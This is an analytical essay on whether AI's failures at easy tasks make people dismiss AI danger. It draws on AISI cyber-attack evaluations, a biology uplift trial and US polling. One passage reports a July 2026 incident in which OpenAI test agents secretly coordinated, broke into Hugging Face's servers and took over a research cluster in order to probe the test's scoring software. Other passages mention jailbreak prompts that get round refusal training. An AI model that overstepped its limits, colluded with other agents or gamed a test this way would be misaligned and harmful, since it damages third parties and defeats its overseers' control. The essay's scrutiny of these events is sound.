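Failing a simple question can be a poor guide to whether a system has a dangerous skill. Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose walking every time Wunderlich and Jo asked it the plain car-wash question. The AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body, has also tested the model's ability to find and exploit weaknesses in computer systems. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing* (2026) estimates that the model would succeed 80% of the time at tasks of this kind that take human experts 16 minutes.

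Sixteen minutes of expert work is far from a catastrophe, but later models have done much better. No model could complete AISI's expert-level security tasks before April 2025. A year later, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview succeeded at them 73% of the time. A sceptic can reply that hacking is only one skill and doesn't amount to general competence. That may be true, but it is a reason to dismiss the danger only if a catastrophe requires more than one skill.

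### Harm that needs only a peak

Yoshua Bengio, one of the best-known AI researchers, rejected that claim in February 2026, when he launched the International AI Safety Report in India. According to Rediff's *AGI Dream 'Meaningless'* (2026), he said it had become meaningless to talk about AI reaching human level, because future systems would be "extremely stupid and weak in some ways and dangerous in the wrong hands". The safety report said that criminals and state-linked attackers were already using general-purpose AI, and that nobody yet knows whether attackers or defenders will benefit more.

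Transformer's *AI doesn't need to be general to be dangerous* argues that an expert who wanted to develop a new biological weapon would need only an AI system that was very good at biology, not one that could do everything a person can. The article compares such a system to a toddler with a gun. The comparison is only partly apt, because a large attack needs planning, which a toddler can't do. In the biological example, the expert does the planning.

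In cases of misuse, a person chooses the goal, notices the system's mistakes and does whatever it can't do. The system's weaknesses then matter only if the person can't make up for them. In cases of autonomous harm, nobody is directing the system towards the harmful result, so it has to manage without this help. Transformer's article accepts that the risk of people losing control of AI depends on general intelligence, but says the risks of biological, cyber and radiological attacks do not.

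Some weaknesses make misuse easier. Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, but according to The Yale Review, users can often get around this training with cleverly worded prompts. Morris and colleagues give the example of a model that is very good at cyberattacks but bad at resisting such prompts. Criminals could exploit that weakness to use the model for attacks.

### Repeated attempts at a long attack

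An unreliable system can still be useful to an attacker who can try many times. AISI built a simulated company network called "The Last Ones", in which an attack takes 32 steps from first exploring the network to controlling all of it. AISI estimates that human experts would need about 20 hours to complete the attack. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* (AISI, 2026) reports that Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, succeeding in three of ten attempts. Mythos Preview averaged 22 steps, and the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

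A success rate of 30% sounds poor, but it requires a high success rate at each step. If every step has the same chance of success, p, and one failure ends the attempt, then

p³² = 0.3, so p = 0.3^(1/32) ≈ 0.963

or about 96% per step. If attempts are independent, the chance that at least one in ten succeeds is

1 − (1 − 0.3)¹⁰ = 1 − 0.7¹⁰ ≈ 0.97

or 97%. An attacker who needs only one success would therefore find this system much more useful than an employer who needs it to work every time.

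The same assumptions also support the sceptic, because they imply that plans quickly become much harder as they get longer. In the table, the success rate stays at 96.3% per step and only the number of steps changes.

| Steps in the plan | One attempt succeeds | At least one in 10 succeeds | At least one in 100 succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 30% | 97% | Almost 100% |
| 64 | 9% | 61% | Over 99.9% |
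| 128 | 0.8% | 8% | 56% |

Each assumption is questionable. The steps were probably not equally hard. If the odds of success had been the same at every step, the average attempt would have completed about 18 steps, but Mythos Preview averaged 22. Its three complete attempts account for 96 of the roughly 220 steps it completed, so its seven failed attempts averaged about 18 steps each, compared with about 12 under equal odds. This suggests that most steps were easy for the model and a few difficult ones stopped it.

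If a few steps cause most of a model's failures, improving at those steps could make it do much better overall. AISI later tested a newer version of Mythos Preview, which finished the attack in six of ten attempts, double the earlier rate. Assuming every step is equally likely to succeed, its success rate per step had risen only from 96.3% to 98.4%.

Ten attempts are also too few for a precise estimate. A true success rate anywhere from about 7% to 65% is reasonably consistent with three successes in ten. At 7%, ten more attempts would produce at least one success only about half the time.

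The assumption that attempts are independent is more doubtful for networks other than the one AISI used. Suppose a model can always break into three networks out of ten and never into the other seven. Its overall success rate is 30%, but trying the same network ten times doesn't help. AISI did find differences between networks. The first version of Mythos Preview never finished the attack on a second simulated network, "Cooling Tower", which represents industrial control systems. The newer version finished it in three of ten attempts.

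AISI says that its simulated networks also had no active defenders or defensive software, and that the model wasn't penalized for actions that would have set off security alerts. The model started with access to the network, which a real attacker would first have to gain. AISI concludes that Mythos Preview can attack small, weakly defended company networks on its own, but can't say whether the model could attack well-defended ones.

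Defenders would make repeated attempts much less useful. Suppose each attempt still has a 30% chance of success, but half of the failed attempts alert someone who shuts the attacker out for good. Even with unlimited attempts, the attacker's chance of success is then 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.7 × 0.5), or about 46%. If every failure gets the attacker shut out, the chance is 30%.

Repeated attempts can be cheap when nobody is watching. According to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* (2026), one full attempt on an AISI network cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, which anyone can download. At those prices, 100 attempts would cost about $8,500 or $119. But these models are weaker than Mythos Preview, and even cheap attempts are useless if the system has almost no chance of getting past a difficult step.

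An attacker can also use more computing power on each attempt. *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, AISI's paper on the two simulated networks, reports that models got further as they used more computing power, with no sign of levelling off. Each tenfold increase added about the same amount of progress.

Retrying works well in hacking because the attacker can see whether an attempt worked. This also makes hacking easier to train, as it does coding and mathematics. That is one reason to expect models to be very good at hacking even while they give poor advice about everyday errands.

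So far the real world has been calmer than the simulations might suggest. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* (2026) reports sceptics' argument that GPT-5.5 matches Mythos Preview on a range of security tests, yet its release did not lead to a catastrophe. This is fair evidence against the most alarming predictions, but it doesn't show whether there was no catastrophe because of good defences, the models' refusal to help attackers or a lack of people who wanted to do that much damage.

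### Novices in a laboratory

Biology is a harder test of the idea that a person can make up for a system's weaknesses, because the work takes weeks and depends on manual skill. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised controlled trial with 153 people who had little or no laboratory experience. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants worked without guidance on tasks that together resemble the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. Everyone had internet access, and half could also use the leading language models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests.

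The main measure was how many people completed the three core tasks. Four of the 77 participants with language models did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 who had only the internet (6.6%). The models of the time already outperformed experts on written tests of laboratory knowledge, so this result strongly supports sceptics who say test scores overstate what AI can do in practice.

The models did not help more because they were weak where the novices were, so neither could correct the other. In one task, participants had to choose pieces of DNA and the chemicals to join them, and the models often gave wrong answers. Participants with models asked for their first materials sooner, but they asked for the right ones at about the same rate as the others. Both groups said that YouTube had helped them most. Between the second and eighth weeks, participants with models came to think the models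 were less useful, while those without them became more convinced that the models would have helped.

Too few people succeeded in the trial to rule out an effect from the models. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% and 40%, and the much lower actual rates left the trial with only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. The result is consistent with the models cutting the success rate to a quarter or multiplying it by 2.6.

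Other measures favoured the models. Participants who had them got further at 21 of the 22 stages that Hong and colleagues tracked. The researchers also combined the results of all five tasks and estimated that the models made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it is weaker evidence than a planned one. Still, the upper end of the range makes a very large benefit unlikely for these models and users.

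Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst case. Novices may not notice when a model's answer is wrong, but someone with training can judge it and ask a better question, so the trial doesn't test Transformer's example, in which the person misusing the system is already an expert. Newer models and better software could also help more. But participants didn't have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory, which would make a real project harder than the trial.

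### How much depends on people

The trial fits a more general argument for scepticism. Morris and colleagues write that catastrophic acts, such as planning a biological attack, usually require a combination of reasoning, technical knowledge and programming rather than a single narrow skill. A very uneven system may therefore be a specialist that needs people to fill the gaps between its skills. They think this arguably makes it less likely to escape human control than a system with no serious weaknesses.

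This gives some support to people who find simple failures reassuring, but only about autonomous harm. Even that reassurance may not last, because a system needs people less as its weakest abilities improve. Morris and colleagues also raise the possibility that a system with fairly competent weakest abilities and great strength in the wrong areas could bring serious risks earlier than people expect from its general level.

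The best-known sceptical case hardly depends on AI's failures at simple tasks. In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who study the effects of technology on society, argue that AI will change the world as earlier technologies did. After a system is invented, organisations still have to learn to use it. In slides with the same title, Narayanan expects the transformation to take decades.

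Narayanan and Kapoor also think that people and organisations will keep control of AI, and that more and more human work will consist of controlling it. They discuss the risks of accidents, arms races, misuse and systems that pursue the wrong goals, and don't claim that these risks are zero. Narayanan says of society's readiness for catastrophic risks, "We have work to do but we're on track".

They differ from many people who worry about catastrophe mainly in the policies they want. They favour resilience, which means having many defences across society so that no single failure is disastrous. They oppose drastic measures based on the fear that people won't be able to control a superintelligent system, because they think such measures would do harm if AI turns out to be a normal technology. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*,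 they criticise attempts to keep powerful AI out of the wrong hands for relying on a single barrier. They also warn that governments which neglect resilience may later have to take harsher, less effective measures.

AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* rejects Narayanan and Kapoor's claims that advanced AI will spread slowly, that there are strict limits on the speed of progress, and that controlling a system is enough even if its goals differ from those of its developers. Another reply, *AI is Not Normal Technology*, accepts that the effects may be gradual at first but denies that this makes AI similar to earlier technologies. It says some of Narayanan and Kapoor's policies may be right anyway, though for nearly opposite reasons.

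The danger from an unreliable system depends a lot on who is using it. A hospital or bank has good reason to adopt one slowly, because it would bear the consequences of the mistakes. A criminal can often leave those consequences to other people. The argument from slow adoption is therefore stronger for jobs than for misuse. Narayanan and Kapoor make a separate argument about misuse, that society can strengthen its defences. The AISI results are consistent with that argument, since they were all obtained on networks that nobody was defending. They also suggest that organisations with weak defences may not have long to improve them.

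### When the failures are the danger

Some people worry about AI systems because they are unreliable. Melanie Mitchell, the computer scientist who wrote the Yale Review essay, emphasises that the systems make bizarre and unpredictable mistakes and can't reliably detect when they should be uncertain. This makes it hard to decide what to trust them with and how closely to supervise them. In this view, failure at an easy task is a warning of what might happen if people put the system in charge of something important.

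Copies of a model can also repeat the same mistake. If 100 people did the same job, they would probably make different errors, and colleagues might catch some of them. But a company that gave all 100 jobs to one of the models that always failed the car-wash question could get the same wrong answer 100 times.

Morris and colleagues describe a related danger, the "Golem Problem". In Jewish legend, a golem is a clay figure that obeys its maker, sometimes with disastrous results. An AI golem would have superhuman ability in a narrow field but lack the common sense to use it safely, so it might pursue a narrow goal without anticipating the consequences. Its incompetence at ordinary things, which some people take as a reason to dismiss AI danger, would be part of what made it dangerous.

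Live Science's opinion piece *We're not about to awaken an evil digital god* (2026) similarly argues that AI is much more likely to be a disappointment than a conqueror, partly because it depends on electricity, chips and technicians that people can cut off. It describes the most worrying systems as "incomplete intelligences acting on narrow objectives" that people have connected to critical infrastructure. It predicts that cyberattacks will cause great financial damage without threatening humanity's existence. Someone can therefore believe that unreliable AI is seriously harmful and still doubt that it could cause the worst kind of catastrophe.

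An incident in July 2026 combined very strong ability in one area with poor judgement. OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit weaknesses in software, using AI agents that were supposed to work separately. Many of the agents found a way to communicate with each other, and some broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, without being told to.

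METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged messages and about 700 had taken part in the attack. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents ran their own code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and obtained a limited amount of private data. They also gained full control of one of OpenAI's research clusters, but OpenAI says the incident did not affect its customers' data.

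The reasoning that the agents wrote out as they worked shows that they were trying to pass the test. Many had tasks that were impossible because of mistakes in the test, and they rarely gave up. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model before the incident, and 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed with each other during the attack came from those 198. METR concluded that the main purpose of the attack was to find out how the test's scoring software worked.

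Most of the agents already had an answer that would have passed. They continued because they wrongly assumed the scoring software would also check how they had obtained it. OpenAI says their scores did not improve. The agents spent days breaking into another company's computers, whereas a sensible employee with an impossible task would have told a manager. In some of their written reasoning, they noted that the attack was probably outside the scope of their task.

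In Fortune (2026), a Hugging Face employee who helped write the company's account of the incident said that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and had behaved somewhat cautiously. This makes the incident a good example of the Golem Problem, but not of an AI system that wants to do harm.

METR's investigators spent only six days at OpenAI, which could remove confidential information from the published report. They had so much material to read that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. But OpenAI's own report supports METR's central point that the agents were trying to do well on a test.

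The incident is strong evidence that a system can do real harm without good general judgement or a criminal directing it. It is much weaker evidence that such a system could cause a catastrophe, because the damage was limited and OpenAI had deliberately run the models with fewer safeguards than its public products have. CyberScoop quotes a finding from OpenAI's own tests that the models' tendency to break into infrastructure can fall more than a hundredfold with the software and instructions that ChatGPT uses. Even a rate 100 times lower could still matter in a product with a very large number of users.

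The incident is evidence both for and against Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that people will stay in control. OpenAI did stop the agents, and better safeguards might have prevented the attack. But according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), the company missed or failed to act on several signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments. In late May, one of its teams saw an agent gain forbidden access to the internet. The alert that led OpenAI to discover the attack came on 19 July, eight days after the agents first broke into Hugging Face.

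## Whether the public dismisses the danger, and why

More Americans are worried about AI than excited by it. In June 2026 the Pew Research Center, a non-partisan polling organisation, asked US adults how they felt about the growing use of AI in daily life. Pew's *Democrats are now more worried than Republicans about AI* (2026) reports that 52% were more concerned than excited, 9% were more excited than concerned, and 37% felt both equally. In 2021 the figures were 37%, 18% and 45%. Almost all of the change came between 2022 and 2023, when ChatGPT was new, and the share who were more concerned has stayed between 50% and 52% since.

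Mint's *73% of young Americans fear AI will mean fewer jobs* dates its survey to 22–28 June. It probably draws on the same survey as *Americans Are Open to AI in Healthcare* (Yam, Kikuchi and Pasquini, 2026), for which Pew surveyed 3,488 adults that week.

These figures make it hard to claim that the public as a whole dismisses AI danger. But someone who is more concerned than excited may be thinking of their job, their children's homework or fake videos, and may never have considered a catastrophe. Other polls include separate questions about what AI can do, whether it does harm, and whether it could end humanity.

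### Ability, harm and catastrophe in the polls

Americans still have a low opinion of AI's abilities. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026), part of a series with Bentley University, asked whether AI does various tasks better than people, worse, or about as well. Americans rated AI worse at every task included in both the 2023 and 2026 surveys. The share who said "worse" fell by seven percentage points for driving, six for financial advice and five for medical advice, but most of the change was towards "about as well", not "better". The tasks Gallup names are everyday ones, so the results don't show whether people know about AI's strongest abilities, in mathematics and in finding software flaws.

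The public also has a low opinion of AI's judgement. In an Economist/YouGov poll of 1,604 citizens, taken between 29 May and 1 June, three-quarters thought AI incapable of making ethical decisions (Weimer, 2026, *Americans See AI's Promise. They Just Don't Trust It*).

Among Gallup's respondents, 39% said that AI does more harm than good, up from 31% in 2025. Another 52% said it does equal amounts of both, and 9% said it does more good. The share who saw AI as mainly harmful was almost the same in 2023, at 40%, although fewer people then thought that AI could match humans at some tasks.

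Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (30 September 2026) found a more negative view than Gallup did. Asked about their day-to-day lives, 53% of respondents expected AI to do more harm than good, and 34% expected more good than harm. Some of the difference is probably due to the answer choices, since most of Gallup's respondents chose the middle one.

In the same Quinnipiac poll, 38% of adults were very concerned and 35% somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival, while 25% were not so concerned or not concerned at all. Other polls that month found similar concern. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports a survey of 2,051 adults, interviewed on 16–18 September, in which most worried that AI models would harm people on their own, and even more worried that people would use the models to harm others. The Express Tribune's *Majority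 of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reports that about two-thirds of Americans see at least a moderate risk of AI destroying humanity.

The numbers are lower when the question is stricter. The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* reports an October poll by ABC News, the Washington Post and Ipsos, in which 33% saw a high risk of human extinction from the growth of AI. That compares with 73% for hacking into secure computer systems and 65% for the loss of many jobs. When YouGov asked in 2026 about extinction caused by "a technology", without naming AI, 41% were concerned and 45% were not, according to its *Vast majorities of Democrats and Republicans are concerned about technology's effect*.

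Quinnipiac's 73% and Ipsos's 33% could both be right. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at one in a hundred may well be concerned, because the outcome would be so bad, but would probably not call the risk high. The share who dismiss the possibility of catastrophe is closer to the quarter who told Quinnipiac they were not concerned, and some of them may still worry about lesser harms.

The September polls also came at an unusual time, just after leaders of AI companies had warned about their own technology and OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face. In April 2023 YouGov (2023) asked 20,810 adults how concerned they were that AI might cause "the end of the human race on Earth", and 46% were very or somewhat concerned. MarketingProfs' *How Concerned Are Americans About AI?* reports a late 2024 survey that asked 1,110 adults almost the same question and found that 36% were concerned.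 Concern about extinction can evidently fall and rise by ten points or more in a few years, so one month's result does not reliably predict the next.

If doubts about AI's reliability usually led to dismissal, people who distrust AI should be fairly relaxed about it. They aren't. Texas Scorecard's *Poll Finds Americans Are Increasingly Opposed to Data Center Construction* (2026) gives two results from a Quinnipiac poll of 1,397 adults in March. In that poll, 76% thought they could trust AI hardly ever or only some of the time, and 80% were very or somewhat concerned about it. Even if everybody who trusted AI more than that was concerned, the overlap must be at least

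76% + 80% − 100% = 56%

of all adults. At least 56 of every 76 people who distrusted AI, or about 74%, were therefore also concerned. The poll asked about concern in general and not about catastrophe, but it does show that most people who doubt AI do not find it harmless.

### Worry that does not lead to action

People can worry about a danger without acting on it. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested which warnings about AI would make people most likely to act, for example by signing a petition or contacting their local representative. They wrote 18 messages, three on each of six themes: jobs, children, mental health, inequality, weapons of mass destruction, and existential risk, such as human extinction.

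On 20 and 21 October 2025, 1,063 people in the United States took the test online. Each answered 15 questions. Each question showed four of the 18 messages, chosen at random, and the respondent picked the most and least compelling. The researchers scored the messages by these choices. Each person saw each message about three times on average (15 × 4 / 18 ≈ 3.3).

Jobs was the strongest theme, followed by children. Existential risk was the weakest overall. It ranked last or second to last in most demographic groups, and its best reported result was fourth of six, among 18- to 24-year-olds.

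Trippenbach and colleagues conclude that campaigners should talk about jobs and children instead of extinction. They offer three reasons why warnings of extinction fail: people avoid reminders of death, underestimate accelerating growth, and engage less with dangers unconnected to their own lives. None of these reasons involves AI making silly mistakes. The team took them from earlier psychological research and did not check them in its test.

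The test measured which messages people preferred, not what they believed, so one theme would have come last even if all 18 messages had alarmed everybody. A respondent might also accept that AI could destroy humanity but think a petition would do nothing to prevent it. And with only three messages per theme, a single clumsy one can drag down the average. One mental health message, about an AI therapist, did so badly that it pulled the whole theme below zero. Messages about weapons of mass destruction, also a catastrophic danger, did moderately well, so the size of the danger doesn't seem to be what puts people off.

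In June 2025 the same project surveyed about 2,000 people in each of five countries: the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland. Respondents ranked the use of AI as a less important problem than war, climate change, mental health and unemployment. This ranking doesn't show that they dismissed the danger, because a person can think AI is dangerous and still think war is more urgent.

### Why some people reject the extinction warning

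In 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published a one-sentence statement saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, like reducing the risks of pandemics and nuclear war. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, found that 59% of Americans agreed with it and 26% disagreed. It then asked a new sample of 1,101 people whether they agreed and why. Rethink Priorities' *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* sorts the reasons given by the 342 who disagreed, some of whom gave more than one.

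| Reason for disagreeing | Share of the 342 | Is it about AI's abilities? |
|---|---|---|
| Other problems matter more | 36.0% | No |
| AI will not cause extinction | 23.4% | Usually not stated |
| AI is not a threat yet | 21.6% | Sometimes |
| People will keep AI under control | 8.8% | Mostly about people's power over it |
| AI has benefits | 8.8% | No |
| AI is not capable of causing harm | 5.0% | Yes |
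| The fear comes from science fiction | 2.9% | No |
| AI has no body | 0.6% | Yes |

Only two of the eight reasons are directly about what AI can do, and about 19 people in total gave them. Even these people seldom mentioned AI's mistakes. Four of the five published examples under "not capable" are about sentience, consciousness or emotion, which a letter-counting test could not reveal.

The 21.6% who said "not yet" are harder to classify, because some only meant that the danger was decades away, while others pointed to AI's present weakness. One respondent wrote, "I can't even get Siri to reliable dictate my text messages", and so felt that extinction was not close. Another thought that hallucinations would probably keep AI from ever being in a position to cause extinction.

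If all the "not yet" answers were about ability, about 27% of those who disagreed with the warning, or 8% of the whole sample, gave an ability-related reason. If none were, the figures are under 6% and under 2%. Either way, most people who rejected the warning gave some other reason.

Respondents could also disagree with the statement without dismissing the danger. Several objected only to the comparison with nuclear war, and one thought governments using AI against their own people were a greater danger than a rogue AI. Rethink Priorities warns that people may not know the true reasons for their opinions and may make up plausible ones when asked. The sample was not representative of the country, and the answers date from about 2023, when chatbots were weaker and fewer people had used one.

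### People who argue from AI's mistakes

Writers in 2026 have drawn different conclusions from AI's mistakes, and few say that AI is harmless. In June, Dorf on Law's *What If Intelligence Cannot Be Created Artificially (I Ask Innocently)?* (2026) reported that Google's AI search results gave the wrong score and the wrong winner for a football game. Because a score is so easy to look up, the post asks of AI, "If it cannot even collect data competently, can it do anything?" This is a clear case of human projection, since it judges AI's other abilities by its failure at a task that people find easy. But the question is about whether AI is useful, and someone could answer no and still worry about what AI does to the people who rely on it.

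Welborn (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Is Still Quite 'Dumb'*, shared a column by Ross Pomeroy, who uses AI's mistakes to rebut the investor Marc Andreessen's claim that artificial general intelligence has arrived. Pomeroy defines artificial general intelligence as AI that matches or exceeds people's cognitive abilities on any task. By that definition his argument is sound, because one clear failure on an easy task shows that a system doesn't qualify. His argument leaves open whether such a system could be dangerous.

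The closest thing to a claim that the models are harmless comes from a political blog, Moon of Alabama. *Those ‘Scary’ AI Models Are Still Only Slop* (24 April 2026) calls them "probabilistic language prediction tools" that simulate answers by adding one probable word after another. This argument rests on how the models work rather than on a mistake, but it has the same gap. The words a system predicts can be code, so it can write a working attack on a computer network, as Claude Mythos Preview did in AISI's tests that spring.

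Some people who worry about catastrophe fear that such views will turn into capability denial, the refusal to accept that AI systems can do things they have been shown to do. An essay on an online forum about AI risk describes how this might happen. Many people already dislike AI, it argues, and people tend to believe that something they dislike is bad in every way, including at its job. AI's great successes, such as predicting the shapes of proteins, take some knowledge to appreciate, while a bad customer-service bot annoys everyone. People who think AI is stupid then find it absurd that it could end the world, because stupid things don't seem frightening.

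The essay's evidence is thin, as its author admits. It consists mostly of comment threads, including some in which people insisted that real videos of humanoid robots were AI-generated. Some robot videos are animations, so some suspicion is reasonable. The author looked for polls on capability denial and found none, and suggested that pollsters ask how much people think AI's abilities are exaggerated or faked.

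In the discussion below the essay, a volunteer for PauseAI, which campaigns to halt the development of more powerful AI systems, reported talking regularly to college students and to strangers on the street. The most common objection the volunteer hears is that AI won't be very powerful, and the next is that nothing can be done. Another participant described clever friends who dismiss the risks because they dismiss AI's abilities. Both accounts are anecdotal. The volunteer gave no count, and people who already agreed with the campaign would have had no reason to object.

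The volunteer's experience is hard to reconcile with the Rethink Priorities survey, where only 5% of those who disagreed said that AI was incapable of harm. The difference may come from the survey's wording, which mentioned pandemics and nuclear war and so led people to answer that those were worse. A campaigner on the street talks about AI alone, so the listener is more likely to object to the claims about AI. Rethink Priorities would also have sorted many answers like "It won't be very powerful" under "not yet".

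### Other reasons for dismissing the danger

People may dismiss the warnings as marketing, since a company that says its product could destroy the world is also saying that the product is powerful. This argument is easy to find in blogs and columns, but the polls suggest that it persuades only a minority. The PauseAI volunteer meets it very often online but only rarely in person. If it were common among the public, people who distrust the companies should doubt the warnings. But in Quinnipiac's September poll, 74% of adults had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies and 73% were concerned about human survival, so at least 47% were both distrustful and concerned. *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore, 2026) also describes a Politico poll in which most Americans believed the AI leaders' own warnings.

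Dislike of the companies could make people want to believe that the products are useless, as the essay on capability denial suggests, or it could make them expect the worst of whatever the companies build. In the five-country survey, 42% thought that AI developers did not have the public's interests and safety in mind, and 33% thought they did. Trippenbach and colleagues suggest that less well-off people see AI as one more part of a system that already works against them. If so, dislike adds to concern. The American polls fit this explanation better than they fit denial, because distrust and concern are both very common in them.

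More evidence supports political loyalty as an explanation. The table shows the share of each group that was more concerned than excited about AI (Pew) and the share that was concerned about AI ending humanity (YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*).

| | 2023 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Democrats, more concerned than excited | 46% | 56% |
| Republicans, more concerned than excited | 59% | 49% |
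| Liberals, concerned about AI ending humanity | 42% | 61% |
| Conservatives, concerned about AI ending humanity | 45% | 44% |

In the October poll by ABC, the Post and Ipsos, 24% of Republicans saw a high risk of extinction from AI, compared with 40% of Democrats. AI's simple failures can't easily explain this gap, because both sides could see the same screenshots of them. Some Republicans may be following President Donald Trump, who has called warnings about AI a "hoax". But in YouGov's figures, conservatives' level of worry hardly changed, and the gap opened because liberals became much more worried. Party may therefore explain the rise in concern among liberals better than it explains dismissal among conservatives.

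Party also matters less for some questions than for others. In an October poll by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC, about three-quarters of Democrats and half of Republicans said AI was developing too fast, but most people in both parties thought it highly important for the government to keep AI under human control (Los Angeles Times, *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*, 2026). CBS News found that views did not closely follow party. A Clearer Thinking study in October 2025 found no significant effect of political alignment on overall concern, and its full statistical model, which included several personal characteristics, explained only 8% of the differences between people. In Britain, the research organisation NatCen (2025) found that people's views of AI's benefits and disadvantages were linked to their politics.

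The best-supported explanation for why people give the danger a low priority is that it seems far off. Two of the three most common reasons in the Rethink Priorities survey concern timing or urgency, and both fit this explanation. It would also explain why Americans rate hacking and job losses as much higher risks than extinction. It partly overlaps with the argument about simple failures, because people who say the danger is far off have to judge how far AI still has to go, and a chatbot that gets a football score wrong makes that distance look longer. One respondent who put climate change first added that AI "being that powerful is a ways off".

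### When mistakes raise concern

Mistakes can also make people more worried. On 1 October 2026 Random Lengths News published a column by Nolan Higdon, a media scholar who thinks that fear of superintelligent machines is "far too friendly to AI". His evidence includes hallucinations, invented legal cases in lawyers' briefs, and a search engine that helped a con artist by confirming that he had played for a famous American football team. Higdon still concludes that AI threatens civilisation, because people are handing important decisions to systems that don't understand them, and he wants the government to regulate AI.

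Higdon even reads the July attack on Hugging Face this way. Agents that break out of a test and into another company's computers alarm him because they can't follow basic instructions, whereas people worried about powerful AI are alarmed by how capable the agents are. He also says that a recent mathematical success by AI is believed to have come from stealing the work of human researchers. If that isn't true, he is denying a real ability without dismissing the danger.

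Many Americans share his unease about serious uses, though the polls don't cover their reasons. Yam and colleagues found that 60% were uncomfortable with AI in tasks such as diagnosis and treatment, twice as many as were comfortable. In Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge*, 34% would let AI help with hiring but not make the final decision, and 26% would let it help with parole decisions.

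But fear of mistakes can't be the whole reason. Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) asked in March who should read medical scans if AI had proved more accurate than a human. Even then, 81% wanted both, 14% wanted only a human, and 3% wanted only the AI. Some people would want a person involved even if AI made no mistakes, perhaps to have somebody to question or hold responsible.

Frequent users of AI see more of its mistakes, so their views might show whether mistakes reassure or alarm people, but the evidence conflicts. Chapman University's spring 2026 survey of American fears found that heavy users worried less about AI. Marketplace's *AI is high on the list of what Americans fear most* (2026) could not determine from the data whether use had reassured them or they had been enthusiasts from the start. In an older YouGov survey, 63% of people who used AI tools somewhat or very often were at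 least somewhat concerned about AI ending humanity, compared with 37% of those who never used them. The late-2024 survey also found more concern among people who said they knew a great deal about AI, 49% compared with 36% overall.

Young adults use chatbots heavily and have become more negative about AI. Gallup found that 47% of Americans under 30 now think AI does more harm than good, up from 30% in 2023. Frequent users also see more of AI's successes, and they may be using quite different products, as in Karpathy's account of two groups who talk past each other. So comparing users with non-users can't isolate the effect of seeing a mistake.

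### An experiment that would separate the explanations

None of these polls varied what people had seen of AI before they answered, so none can show whether a simple failure lowers concern. The experiment by Aikaterina Manoli and colleagues came closer, but it showed people an AI system doing harm, not one that looked stupid.

A suitable experiment would randomly assign people to four groups. One would see a simple AI failure with nothing at stake, such as the car-wash answer. Another would see an equally silly mistake in serious use, such as a wrong dose of medicine. A third would see an expert success, and the fourth would read something neutral, such as an article about a company's new office. Each group should see several examples, because one odd example can distort a result, as the therapist message did in the test by Trippenbach and colleagues.

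Afterwards, everyone would answer the same questions about the three judgements. They would estimate how well AI does at tasks they had not seen, including a dangerous one such as breaking into a computer network. They would also say how much harm they expect from AI in everyday life, how likely a catastrophe is, and whether they support safety tests before a model is released.

If simple failures lead people to dismiss the danger, those who saw the car-wash answer should give lower estimates than the neutral group of both AI's ability and the chance of catastrophe, and should want fewer tests. If only their estimates of ability were lower, they would not have taken the failure as evidence that AI is less dangerous. If the group that saw the medical mistake became more worried while rating AI's ability lower, Higdon's reaction would be the usual one, and the effect of a mistake would depend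 on where it happened.

The experiment would need many people, because the effect is probably small. In the mathematics experiment by Dreyfuss and Raux it was about five percentage points. Suppose half of the neutral group is concerned about catastrophe, and the researchers want an 80% chance of detecting a difference of five points at the usual standard of significance. Each group then needs about

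2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 0.5 × 0.5 / 0.05² ≈ 1,570 people

or nearly 6,300 in all. To detect a difference of two points, each group would need about 9,800. A scale from 0 to 100 would usually need fewer people than a yes-or-no question, and it could also register a change in someone who was already concerned. The researchers should ask again a few weeks later, since a screenshot that changes an answer for five minutes would have little effect on what a voter wants from a government.

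## What the gap does to caution, and what narrows it

Simple failures could delay precautions even if few people consciously reason from a silly answer to a harmless machine. The argument for this has three premises:

1. Governments and companies take precautions once the public thinks AI is powerful.
2. The public judges how powerful AI is by its performance on everyday tasks.
3. The danger depends on AI's peaks, the tasks on which it is far better than people.

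If all three are true, precautions will be late by however long everyday performance takes to catch up with peak performance.

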